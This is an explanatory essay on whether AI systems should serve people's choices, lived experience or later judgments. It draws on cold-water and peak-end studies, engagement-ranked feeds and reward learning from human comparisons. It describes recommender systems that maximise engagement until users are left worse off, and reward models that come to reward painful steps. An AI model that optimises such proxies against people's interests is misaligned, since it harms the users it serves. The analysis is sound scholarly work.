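# Choices, Lived Experience or Later Judgment: Which Should AI Systems Serve?

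## Three measures of what is good for a person

Developers train feed-ranking algorithms, chatbots and many other AI systems to increase some measure taken from their users, such as clicks or ratings, hoping that it tracks what is good for those users. Psychologists and economists have argued for decades about which measure does, because different measures can give conflicting results for the same person over the same few hours.

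A person opens a video feed at eight in the evening to watch one clip and is still watching at eleven. They stay by choice, and if asked at any point how they felt, they would have said "mildly amused". The next day they regret the evening. A system that learns from their choices will encourage more evenings like this, and one that learns from their amusement probably will too, while one that learns from their regret will encourage fewer.

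### Decision, instant, experienced and remembered utility

The usual vocabulary comes from *Back to Bentham?*, in which Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) tried to bring an old meaning of "utility" back into economics. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham used the word for pleasure and pain. Modern economists use it for the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, which they infer from what the person picks. The paper calls this decision utility. On the evening in question, the feed had higher decision utility than bed each time a new clip began.

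Instant utility is how good or bad a single moment feels while it is happening. Remembered utility is how good or bad a person says an episode felt when looking back on it. The remaining quantity is the one nobody reports directly: the sum of instant utility over the whole episode. If $u(t)$ is instant utility at time $t$ and the episode lasts from 0 to $T$, the sum is

$$U = \int_0^T u(t)\,dt = \bar{u} \times T,$$

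where $\bar{u}$ is the average feeling. Kahneman and colleagues derived this adding-up from a set of axioms and called the result "total utility". They used "experienced utility" as a wider label for reports of pleasure and pain, whether people gave them live or in retrospect. From here on, experienced utility means the lived sum only, because so much of the dispute turns on keeping that sum apart from the memory of it.

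The 1997 paper gives an example in which a person's choices don't reflect his experience. A patient with profound amnesia owns two toasters, one of which shocks him whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters. Someone who saw only his choices would never learn about the shock.

The person on the feed may accurately remember the evening as mildly pleasant and still regret it because of the book they did not read or the sleep they lost. "Retrospective judgment" here means any evaluation made after an episode, including regret and judgments of whether it was worthwhile. Remembered utility is the part of that judgment that concerns how the episode felt. Some of the disagreement between the lived sum and the regret also depends on when the episode is taken to end. If it includes a tired and irritable morning, the lived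 sum is lower too.

### The cold-water experiment

A small experiment with cold water is the best-known demonstration that memory and choice can both differ from the sum of moment-to-moment experience. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, had 32 male students put one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In another trial, the students put the other hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the experimenters slowly warmed the water to 15 °C, which is still painful but, for most people, distinctly less so. The order of the trials and the hand used in each varied between students. Throughout, each student turned a dial to show his discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14.

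The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat. Twenty-two of the 32 (69%) chose the longer one. In a rerun without the dial, 24 of 37 did the same.

The longer trial contains all the pain of the shorter one plus another 30 seconds of it, so any sum that counts pain as bad ranks the longer trial lower. For the 21 students who felt the pain clearly ease, mean discomfort fell from 8.5 at 60 seconds to 4.4 at 90 seconds. If the fall was steady, the extra half-minute added about 190 point-seconds of discomfort (30 seconds at an average of 6.45). Seventeen of those 21 students chose the longer trial, as did five of the 11 who felt the pain ease little or not at all.

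Looking back, the students on average rated the longer trial as having less overall discomfort, and these ratings correlated at 0.80 with what they chose. Most of them remembered which trial was longer but made little use of the fact. Their behaviour and their survey answers both favoured the option with more pain, which is a reason to doubt that agreement between the two confirms what is good for a person.

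Kahneman and colleagues called the students' choice a mistake. They found nothing in the students' comments to support the alternative explanation, that the students accepted half a minute of discomfort to get the better memory. The 1997 paper adds that people who compare the two pain profiles side by side, as hypothetical options, almost always avoid the longer one.

### The peak-end rule and how well it holds up

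The proposed explanation is the peak-end rule. It predicts remembered utility $R$ from two moments of the episode, the most intense and the last:

$$R \approx \frac{u_{\text{peak}} + u_{\text{end}}}{2}.$$

For the 21 students whose discomfort eased during the long trial, if their reading at 60 seconds is treated as the peak, the rule gives a remembered discomfort of 8.5 for the short trial and (8.5 + 4.4)/2 = 6.45 for the long one. Most of them preferred the long trial, as the rule predicts. The formula omits the duration $T$, which reflects duration neglect, the finding that an episode's length has little effect on how people remember it.

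Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) established both patterns with short film clips, some pleasant (a coral reef) and some awful (an amputation), each in a short and a long version. Once they had accounted for peak and end, the length of a clip had almost no correlation with how viewers rated it afterwards. The same was true of patients undergoing colonoscopy. Their procedures lasted from 4 to 69 minutes, and the correlation between length and overall rating was 0.03. In a later trial with 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place about a minute longer for a random half of them. The extra minute was uncomfortable, but for many it was milder than what came before. The patients given the extra minute remembered the procedure as less unpleasant and came back for repeat examinations more often, as Armitage (2025) recounts in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*. Armitage's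 own concern is whether doctors may do this without telling patients.

These findings mostly hold outside a handful of famous studies. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All’s well that ends (and peaks) well?*, pooled 174 effect sizes and found a correlation of 0.58 between the peak-end score and people's later evaluations (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66). The score therefore accounts for about a third of the variation in those evaluations. Duration had essentially no effect. One large qualification is that the plain average of all the moments predicted later evaluations about as well as the peak-end score did.

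Studies of richer or milder experiences tend to favour the average. Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues (2019), in *From Experience to Memory*, showed 40 students a virtual-reality film of about 14 minutes with both happy and grim scenes, and the average rating predicted their memory of it better than peak and end. Lim, Yoon and colleagues (2020), in *Retrospective Evaluation of Sequential Events and the Influence of Preference-Dependent Working Memory*, found the same with sequences of pictures, although peak and end still had some predictive power. Mah and Bernstein (2019), in *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults*, tested 988 people aged 2 to 97 with small gifts. The rule implies that a Mars bar followed by a dull lollipop should please people less than the Mars bar alone. In their first experiment the ratings were 5.76 and 5.72 on a seven-point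 scale, so no difference. (A gift of sweets barely has a duration, so this is a test at the rule's outer edge.)

Evidence from daily life gives the peak-end rule more support. In *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025) used experience sampling, asking 1,889 people at intervals during ordinary life how they felt at that moment. Peaks and endings had an outsized influence on later judgments of well-being, but the size of that influence depended on how the later question was worded.

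Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) review this literature in *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* and conclude that the peak-end rule "competes with an averaging rule". The peak-end rule predicts evaluations best when an episode is intense and divides into clear parts. It also becomes less predictive with time, and in one study it stopped predicting evaluations between three and seven weeks after the event. People give duration more weight when something draws their attention to it. An evening of mildly amusing videos that trails off around eleven is close to the worst case for the peak-end rule, because it is neither intense nor clearly divided.

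Memory is therefore a decent guide to the lived sum only when episodes are equally long, because the peak-end score, like an average, leaves out $T$. Kahneman and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people judged another person's discomfort from ratings taken every five minutes. They judged the series 2-5-8-4 much less unpleasant than 2-5-8. The extra five minutes lower the peak-end score from 8 to 6 and the average from 5 to 4.75, but raise the sum from 15 to 19. Strijbosch's students all watched for nearly the same time, so their study could not distinguish an average from a sum. Duration neglect is the most robust finding here, and sessions on a feed differ in length more than in almost anything else.

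### What AI systems learn from

A recommender system selects and orders items such as posts, videos or songs for a user. A typical one starts from a pool of candidates, predicts how likely this user is to react to each in various ways (click, share, linger), and combines the predictions into a score:

$$\text{score} = \sum_a w_a \, P(\text{reaction } a).$$

The highest-scoring items fill the feed, often after a further adjustment for variety. Recorded behaviour of this kind is called engagement. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), a review of the field, notes that designers choose engagement signals as indicators of value and that the two do not always match. If the designer has a view of what is good for the user, it enters the system through the weights $w_a$.

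Chatbots learn from people by a different route, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to many such comparisons, so that the gap between two answers' scores predicts which one a person will prefer:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Further training then makes the chatbot more likely to give answers with high scores $r$, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The people who compare answers are often paid raters looking at somebody else's question, so their verdict, even if careful and expert, is not the user's own choice, feeling or later judgment.

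The signals that reach these systems differ both in what they measure and in when the measurement happens.

| Signal | What it records | When | Nearest measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Click | A pick based on a title and picture | Before the item | Decision utility |
| Watch time | How long the person stays | During | Decision utility |
| Instruction or setting | What the person says they want | Usually before | Stated preference |
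| Thumbs-up | Approval of an item or answer | Right after | Remembered utility, mixed with a verdict on quality |
| In-feed question | How an item felt, or whether it was worth seeing | After the item, mid-session | Instant or remembered utility, or a judgment of worth |
| Later survey | Feeling, worth or regret | Hours to weeks after | Retrospective judgment |

Clicks and watch time are evidence of revealed preference, which is what observers infer a person wants from behaviour alone. A click is more clearly a choice than watch time is, but it depends on the person's prediction of what the video will be like, and a misleading thumbnail makes that prediction less accurate. *Agentic AI* (2026) gives this as one explanation for why YouTube moved its main target from clicks to watch time around 2011–2012. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that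 high-volume behavioural data, which include both signals, over-represent fast, emotional reactions.

Watch time builds up during an experience, as a measure of lived experience should, but it doesn't record how any minute felt. In the formula $\bar{u} \times T$, it gives $T$ but not $\bar{u}$, while a rating afterwards gives roughly $\bar{u}$ but not $T$. A designer with both could at least try to calculate the product. Kahneman and colleagues suggested a similar approach in 1997, which was to ask people separately how long an episode lasted and how it felt on average.

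When an app asks about a 30-second clip right after it ends, the user answers from memory of the clip, but the answer is close to a live report on the evening. If the app asks often enough, the answers approach experience sampling. If it changes the question from "did you enjoy this?" to "was this worth your time?", the answer becomes a retrospective judgment.

*Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) mentions two more signals that researchers have tried using to correct for engagement. One is a "show me less of this" button. Pressing it is behaviour on the platform, but it also states a preference about the future, from someone who has just had the experience. The other is whether the user returns, which researchers have used as a stand-in for long-term satisfaction. Returning is a choice, and if the cold-water result carries over, it will depend on how people remember their visits. People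 may also return just out of habit, even to a feed they regularly regret using.

A thumbs-up for a chatbot's answer is an immediate rating, which the user gives before knowing the consequences. For example, a user might approve of confident tax advice before hearing from the tax office. If they rated the same advice again afterward, that would be a hindsight rating, and it might well be different.

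## Serving what people choose and ask for

The person who watched videos until eleven could have stopped at any point, so a designer who takes choice as the target counts that evening as a success. There is a serious case for this view. Adults are entitled to spend an evening as they like, even badly, and a system that follows their choices leaves the decision with them. The designer also doesn't have to decide what is good for millions of strangers. Someone who stays on the feed for three hours gives up whatever else they could have done, so their choice may be better evidence of what they want than telling a survey that they like documentaries. Even critics of engagement such as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, note that platforms get orders of magnitude less data from surveys than from watching what users do.

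In an online discussion, an engineer on Netflix's recommender system made a practical case for serving what people choose. The engineer did not know how anyone would measure a recommender's alignment with its users' interests, and without a measure could not tell whether the field was making progress. People surely prefer Netflix's suggestions to random ones, the engineer argued, so in a basic sense the system is already aligned. Few subscribers rate anything, and those who say they want uplifting documentaries watch crime shows. If Netflix served the documentaries and more people cancelled, the engineer asked, would that mean their true preference was not to have Netflix? Another participant replied that they had been trying to turn off YouTube's recommendations, which kept them on the site longer than they wanted. They suggested asking, at a minimum, whether the user is better off because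 the recommender exists. That test is reasonable, but it doesn't specify what to measure.

### Behaviour and instructions

Someone who sets a timer to stop watching at nine and is still watching at eleven has stated one preference and revealed another. Recommender systems learn mostly from revealed preferences because they have little else to learn from, whereas chatbot users state a preference in nearly every message.

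OpenAI makes stated preferences central to its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. Under the October 2026 version, models should serve what people value, within boundaries that the company sets, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what people value, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. A new subsection explains how conversations, memories and other context should also inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and judged them philosophically and practically similar, so the update is probably not a major change in OpenAI's approach.

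Giving an instruction takes more thought than letting the next clip play, because the person has to put it into words. Instructions can also cover situations that have not come up yet. But people write them before they know how things will turn out, and sometimes without much thought, as when someone types "Show me another" at half past ten.

### How more engagement can leave people worse off

The case for using people's choices to measure their good depends on whether those choices reflect what they value. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would be fine. Like the host, the platform in their model aims only to benefit the user but can observe only what the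 user does.

Two systems share control of the user. The impulsive one reacts first: with probability $p$, an item appeals to it and the user goes straight on to the next. Otherwise the reflective system decides whether to stay. After each item there is a probability $q$ that the reflective system still wants more, and once it has had enough, it gets nothing further from the feed. Until then each item is worth $\bar{v}$ on average, against a value $W$ for whatever else the person could be doing. The expected number of items watched, $T$, and the expected net value to the user, $S$, are

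$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{\bar{v}-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

In both formulas, the first term covers the items the reflective system wanted and the second covers those watched on impulse afterwards. The reflective system also decides whether to open the app, and opens it only if it expects $S$ to be positive.

Suppose $W = 1$, $\bar{v} = 1.5$ and $q = 0.9$, so that the reflective system wants ten items on average. The platform then finds content with an increasingly strong pull on impulse, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

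| Moreishness ($p$) | Items watched | Net value to the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| just under 0.83 | almost 15 | almost 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

A platform that sees only the middle column sees steady improvement until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why some heavy users announce that they are deleting their accounts. If the platform had instead kept $p$ at zero and found content good enough to hold the reflective system for 15 items, session length would again be about 15, but the net value would be 7.5. The platform can't distinguish these two cases from session length alone.

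Training on session length makes this worse, because the system searches for whatever lengthens sessions. If only moreishness can vary, the system ends up with content that gives the user nothing from the visit. If moreish content is also somewhat better, the value to the user can rise at first, but maximising engagement still reduces it to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues also describe a failure that doesn't involve impulse, in which a long series of instructional videos keeps people watching when they needed only one short video. They prove that engagement is a good target if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Those conditions may hold for some services, but they seem unlikely to hold for a feed of short videos.

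Kleinberg and colleagues' model shows that engagement and value can diverge, but how often they do is an empirical question. The model also assumes that the reflective system's preferences are the person's actual ones. A defender of choice need not accept this, since the self who enjoys the eleventh clip is the same person. The defender can also point out that, in the model, the reflective system makes the decision to open the app. The Netflix engineer similarly argued that because Netflix earns money from subscriptions and not from viewing hours, it has reason to offer what people will keep paying for.

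### Inferring value from many behaviours

Platforms observe much more than session length, and some behaviours are better evidence of value than others. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) tried to measure how much better, using Twitter's records of how millions of users responded to posts it had sent them as notifications. They wanted to estimate the probability that a user values a post, given everything the user did with it. Nobody observes value directly, so the designer has to assume what one behaviour says about it. They assumed that people never press the "See less often" button on a post they value.

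This behaviour serves as the anchor because the posts that people dismissed with the button show how users behave towards things they don't value. The model compares those posts with others to estimate what each behaviour indicates. Starting from even odds, it gave a 65% probability that the user valued the post after a click, 77% after watching a video and 93% after a reply. An earlier version gave 32% after a click, which would make clicking a sign of dislike. This happened because people often open a post to see what it is before they dismiss it. The figure became plausible once the researchers built that link into the model.

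The choice of anchor largely determines what "value" means. Favourites would be an imperfect alternative, because people also mark posts as favourites to bookmark them or to end a conversation. The estimates also rest on rough assumptions, including that users valued none of the notifications Twitter sent at random and half of those its algorithm picked. The 93% estimate for replies is also questionable because, as Milli and colleagues themselves note, people reply to posts that make them angry.

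They checked that the probabilities were in a sensible order, but did not test whether ranking recommendations this way made people better off.

### What users say about engagement-ranked feeds

Researchers can also ask people whether they want what a ranking algorithm picks for them. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten posts Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The users then saw all the posts in random order and reported how each made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

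The posts picked by the ranking made readers feel more of all four emotions in the survey. Anger rose most, by 0.27 standard deviations, compared with 0.12 each for happiness and anxiety, and 0.09 for sadness. Twitter's internal experiments had shown that the same ranking makes people spend more time on the platform, but users said they wanted the ranked posts only very slightly more than the recent ones overall (0.06 standard deviations), and they wanted the ranked political posts less (0.18 standard deviations).

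The researchers then re-ranked each user's roughly 20 posts by what that user said they wanted. The new feed was happier and less angry, but more one-sided. It had fewer posts from the user's political opponents and less hostility towards the user's own side, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A platform with millions of posts to draw on might avoid this, since half of these 20 were there because of engagement. The audit also covered only one algorithm in early 2023, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally.

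A more recent experiment varied the feed itself. William Brady and colleagues, who published the results in *Nature* in 2026, randomly assigned 2,000 American users of the social network Bluesky to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one showed the newest first, and one reduced the influence of extreme users who post a great deal. After the election, people with the third feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. Bluesky's users lean left, and two months is a short time, but random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the Twitter audit that an engagement feed can be the less enjoyable one. (The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a larger experiment during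 the same election, tested five other rankings.)

The Bluesky result is weaker evidence against serving people's choices than it looks. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports that users of the engagement feed saw 57% more political posts after the election than users of the newest-first feed, yet hardly anyone in the study engaged with toxic or divisive posts. Brady attributes this to a small group that produces most of the reactions and an algorithm that spreads what that group reacts to. If so, most people on the engagement feed were getting what other people had chosen, and a feed that gave more weight to each user's own behaviour might have served them better.

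It is less clear whether the third feed's designers avoided judging content. Brady told Kellogg Insight that the team made no top-down decision about content and only evened out whose voices people heard. But Northwestern University says the same algorithm also makes toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive dialogue more likely, which would involve judging content.

### Choosing from memory

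The reflective system in Kleinberg and colleagues' model has to estimate accurately what a visit to the platform will be worth. People base such estimates largely on memory. In *What to Do on Spring Break?*, Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues (2003) asked students how much they expected to enjoy their holiday, how they felt at intervals during it, and how they remembered it afterwards. Only remembered enjoyment directly predicted whether they wanted to take a similar trip. Enjoyment during the holiday affected that wish, if at all, through its effect on memory. The study covered only students on one kind of trip, and it measured the wish to go again, not actual bookings. Its result agrees with the cold-water experiment, where students' choices followed their memories of the discomfort.

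If the same holds for feeds, people will remember something of how the clips felt but little of how long they watched, so the decision to come back is a weaker safeguard than the defender of choice needs. In the model, the harm comes from length, because every extra clip takes time the person could have spent on something else. Someone who underestimates the number of extra clips will keep returning to a feed that leaves them worse off, as the user at $p = 0.9$ in the table would. People would then choose badly within an evening because of impulse and between evenings because of memory.

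### Whether better choices are enough

According to *What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want?* (2022), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, Luke Thorburn, Jonathan Stray and Pri Bengani argue that watching people's choices cannot reveal what they want or what is best for them. These are separate claims. The guest with the chips illustrates the first, because he eats what he does not want to eat. The second would hold even for a guest with perfect self-control, who can want something that is bad for him. "Cannot" is right in the sense that inferring value from behaviour always requires an assumption about what the behaviour means, as the anchoring method does when it assumes what one button means.

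In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) make a related argument about research on recommender systems. Researchers in the field usually claim that these systems make users better off by estimating their preferences and recommending items that satisfy them. Justifying a recommender this way requires a theory of which preferences matter for welfare and how choices reveal them. Khosrowi and Beck argue that the field has no coherent theory of this kind and relies on economic theories that behavioural science and philosophy have since undermined. This is a strong objection to using choice as a measure of welfare, but not to the argument from autonomy, which is that people may choose for themselves whether or not they choose well. However, the autonomy argument is weakest when people choose on impulse from options that an algorithm selected because they prompt impulsive choices.

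Defenders of choice can reply that the remedy is to improve the conditions under which people choose, while still letting them choose. Some of the critics propose such measures. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how much time they want to spend and comparing it with the time they do spend, which indicates how moreish the content is. In their model, break reminders shorten sessions considerably on a very moreish feed but make little difference on others. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* recommends surveys and structured prompts that draw out people's considered preferences. OpenAI's revised Model Spec lists human agency among its five values, meaning that models should strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

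The Netflix engineer's experience is a problem for this reply. The engineer said that customisation and user controls often fail because no one uses them. For people who never open the settings, the designer's default still decides what they see, so the designer still has to make the judgment that choice was supposed to make unnecessary. Anchoring partly addresses this, because a small number of explicit signals can help to interpret everyone else's behaviour, but it works only to the extent that the people who press "See less often" resemble the people who never do.

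## Serving experience as it is lived

If people choose from memory, and memory leaves out how long things lasted, a designer could set aside both choices and memories and go by how each moment feels. For the evening on the video feed, that means adding up three hours of readings at about "mildly amused". Kahneman and colleagues, who made the main case for this in 1997, argued that people live through every minute of an episode, so a memory that gives those minutes the wrong weight is a poor guide to how good the episode was.

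They held that the sum is the right measure only where "a separate value judgment" has already made pleasure and pain the standard. That standard is easy to accept for a colonoscopy but hard for writing a novel. It seems fairly reasonable for an evening of short videos, which most people watch for enjoyment.

### Why add the moments up?

The peak-end rule also turns a series of moments into one number, so the sum needs a defence. Kahneman and colleagues derived it from three axioms. Adding a neutral stretch, neither pleasant nor unpleasant, changes nothing. Making any moment feel better never lowers the total. And replacing one stretch with a better one improves the whole, whatever comes before or after it. Anyone who accepts all three (plus a technical condition) must rank episodes by

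$$U = \int_0^T v\big(u(t)\big)\,dt,$$

where $u(t)$ is instant utility and $v$ is a function that never decreases and has $v(0)=0$. It puts reported feelings on a scale that can be traded off against time. If one minute at −5 is as bad as two minutes at −3, then $v(-5)$ is twice $v(-3)$. When the reports already behave this way, $v$ drops out, which leaves the plain integral of instant utility.

The third axiom, the most demanding, implies separability, which means that the value of one stretch of experience doesn't depend on the stretches before or after it. The axioms also imply time neutrality, which means that an hour at a given level of feeling counts the same whenever it happens. Mitrouchev (2023) objects to both in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*.

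In Mitrouchev's example against separability, John plays football and drinks a beer. If he plays first, the football rates 6 and the beer 7, for a total of 13. If he drinks first, the beer rates 5, but running on a full stomach rates −3, for a total of 2. However, the axiom concerns the order of feelings, not of events, and the total changed because swapping the events changed how each one felt to John. Mitrouchev suggests applying separability only to episodes far enough apart not to affect each other. That seems to me more like good advice about measurement than a correction to the theory.

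The order of videos in a feed matters, because a video that people rate 6 after a dull one may get only 3 after a hilarious one. A designer who wants the highest total of lived experience therefore has to measure sequences of videos as well as single ones.

Against time neutrality, Mitrouchev describes a man who gives little weight to an unpleasant start to the working day (−2) and a lot to playing with his cat in the evening (7). But the man seems to care about what he is doing, not what time it is, so the example is a reason to doubt that feeling is all that counts, which is a different objection. Mitrouchev also sets out the philosopher Derek Parfit's defence of neutrality. Parfit imagined someone who doesn't mind future pain as long as it falls on a Tuesday, and argued that this preference is irrational because no reason supports it. Mitrouchev asks whether people always need reasons.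 Kahneman and colleagues argued, more practically, that discounting the future favours whatever feels good now and does more harm later.

### Is a memory that departs from the sum mistaken?

In a 2010 talk, Kahneman described a man who listened to a superb recording of a symphony that ended with a terrible screech. The man said the screech had ruined the whole experience. Kahneman argued that it had ruined only the memory, because the man had already enjoyed the music.

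One argument for siding with the man is that memories last. Kahneman and the economist Robert Sugden raised this themselves in 2005, in a passage that Mitrouchev quotes. If people see life as a stock of memories, more like a photograph album than a home movie, the life with the highest sum of lived experience may not leave the best album. But looking through an album is also an experience, and the integral can include it. The 1997 theory treats a safari and the slide shows afterwards as a single outcome. In the cold-water experiment, a milder memory could in principle make up for the extra half-minute of discomfort, but only if the students spent a good deal of time recalling it. Lasting memories are therefore a reason to measure experience over a longer period, but they don't justify ignoring duration.

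The philosopher David Velleman made a deeper objection in *Well-Being and Time* (1991). He argued that two lives can contain the same amount of momentary well-being and still differ in value, because a life's value also depends on how its parts relate. Ten years of a bad marriage, followed by divorce and a happy second marriage, may have been wasted. If the couple instead work through their troubles and end up happy together, the same ten years become the foundation of that happiness.

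The reply is that someone in the fourth of those bad years feels no better because of how the story ends. Velleman can accept this, since he thinks a person has interests in their life as a whole as well as in each moment. The disagreement is about whether something can be good for a person without being good for them at any particular time. Even if Velleman is right, his argument doesn't justify the peak-end rule. Half a minute of slightly warmer water doesn't redeem the minute before it, so one can believe that the shape of a life matters and still think the students made a mistake.

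Kahneman came to doubt that people want to maximise lived happiness. In a 2018 interview with *Haaretz*, quoted by Mitrouchev, he said that "people don't want to be happy" in the sense he had defined. He said they want to be satisfied with their lives, which they judge by what they remember and the story they tell. In his 2011 book, he had written that he was his remembering self and that the experiencing self "is like a stranger to me" (quoted in The Marginalian, 2011).

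This is a problem for a designer who wants to serve lived experience, because users may not want that. It is weaker evidence about what is good for them. Life satisfaction is also very different from the memory of 90 seconds of cold water, and people can care about it without wanting to endure extra pain for a better memory. Mitrouchev suggests that if memory is what matters and choices follow memory, choice may be a good measure of welfare after all. That could work for deciding whether to repeat a holiday, but it works less well for the eleventh clip of the evening, which the person may watch on impulse.

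Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has proposed an approach to AI that might avoid picking one self in advance. On the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), discussing his book *Human Compatible*, he argued that machines should be uncertain about what people prefer and should learn from everything people do. He noted that people don't fully know their own preferences and do things in anger that they later regret. A machine designed this way could treat choices, feelings and regrets as different pieces of evidence. It would still need a model of how each relates to what the person prefers. If the experiencing and remembering selves really want different things, more evidence will clarify the conflict without resolving it.

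### Learning rewards from compared clips

Engineers make the same additive assumption when they train robots and game-playing programs from human comparisons. A person compares two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one. The engineers then fit a reward $r$ for each step, assuming that the choice depends on the sum of the rewards in each clip. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, which the chatbot reward models also use, with sums in place of single scores:

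$$P(B \text{ preferred to } A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(\sum_t r(b_t)-\sum_t r(a_t)\right)}}.$$

Suppose that clip A feels like −8, −8, −8, and clip B is the same plus a final −4.

| | Sum | Peak-end score | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clip A | −24 | −8 | −8 |
| Clip B | −28 | −6 | −7 |

A rater who judged by the sums would nearly always prefer A, but under the same formula, one who judges by peak-end scores prefers B with probability $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or about 0.88. The engineers see only the choices and fit a model that assumes sums. The first three steps are the same in both clips and cancel out, so the reward for the final step must account for the whole preference. A probability of 0.88 requires that reward to be +2. The model therefore gives a painful step a positive reward, and a system trained on it will try to add such steps.

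More comparisons don't necessarily fix this. If we add a clip C that ends with two steps at −4, its peak-end score is also −6, so the rater is indifferent between B and C. If the model gives every −4 step the same reward, the reward that best fits equal numbers of A–B and B–C comparisons is about +0.8, which is still positive. Using clips of equal length does help here. If A gets a neutral fourth step, its peak-end score rises to −4 and the rater correctly prefers it to B. But on a feed, the designer often needs to know whether another clip is better than stopping, which means comparing episodes of different lengths.

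Another fix is to weight the moments unequally. Preference Transformer, a method Kim and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns a weight for each step along with its reward. If the worst and last steps each get half the weight, the model can reproduce the rater's choices while keeping the final step at −4. The designer must then decide whether to train the system on the weighted score, which serves memory, or on the unweighted rewards, which serve lived experience. The designer can't tell from the choices alone which combination of weights and rewards is correct, since equal weights and a reward of +2 explain the A–B choice just as well.

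*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) instead uses 876 corrections by 120 people supervising a robot arm, and its method learns from the order of moments. In one version, the robot's behaviour gets steadily worse until the person steps in. In another, inspired by the peak-end rule, it improves to a peak and then gets worse. The simpler version better predicted when people would step in, with an average error of 0.94 seconds against 1.11 in the tuning runs. Corrections have the advantage of depending less on memory, because people make them during the episode. However, Wang scores a whole stretch of behaviour by averaging its steps, and in the example above an average also favours the longer, more painful clip.

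A system can receive correct rewards and still add them up wrongly. In *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias*, Veselý, Todorov and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on two ten-step paths. One gave a reward of 2 at every step, and the other gave 10 at the third step, 6 at the last and nothing otherwise. The steady path was worth more (16.05 against 12.81, after discounting later rewards), but under some training settings the network assigned a higher value to the other path. The bias disappeared with a training method that damps unusually large updates. This was a toy problem, and the researchers' suggestion that the result explains the human peak-end rule is speculative.

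Chatbot training usually gives each reply a single score, so there are no per-step rewards to add up and this fault need not arise in the same form. A rater might still overvalue a long, mediocre reply because it ends well, but the error would be in the rater's score.

### Asking people in the moment

A designer could avoid relying on memory by asking people how they feel while they use a product, or soon afterwards. Oldemburgo de Mello, Cheung and Inzlicht used this method, called experience sampling, to study Twitter use in 2024. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that their study measured feelings within 30 minutes of Twitter use and found lower short-term well-being and more hostility between political camps. These findings are correlations, and a bad day could both lower someone's mood and lead them to use Twitter.

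Stray and colleagues ran an experiment that could test for causes. They recruited 9,386 American users of Facebook, X and Reddit. For six months around the 2024 election, participants either kept the platforms' usual rankings on their desktop computers or got one of five alternatives through a browser extension. The alternatives promoted things like constructive posts or reliable news. The researchers surveyed participants when they joined, just before the election and just before the inauguration. They also put one question a week into people's feeds, hoping to pick up short-term effects as experience sampling does.

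The results differ between measures, and so do the questions.

| Measure | What people reported | Period | Effect of the new rankings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In-feed question | Whether reading the platform made them angry, sad or disgusted | "Today" | None detected |
| Experience index | Meaningful connections, useful learning, negative experiences, content "bad for the world" | Last two weeks | Slightly worse (0.038 standard deviations) |
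| Well-being index | Feeling cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in daily life | Two weeks, in the index's standard form | None detected |

The experiment provides little evidence about instant utility, so it doesn't show that the rankings harmed people's memories but left their lived experience alone. Each user saw the in-feed question about emotions only about once in five weeks, because the researchers chose each week's question at random from five and the others were about politics. Stray and colleagues suggest that a low response rate may explain the lack of detectable effects. The question also asked about "today" rather than the present moment, and it asked about anger, sadness and disgust but not pleasure.

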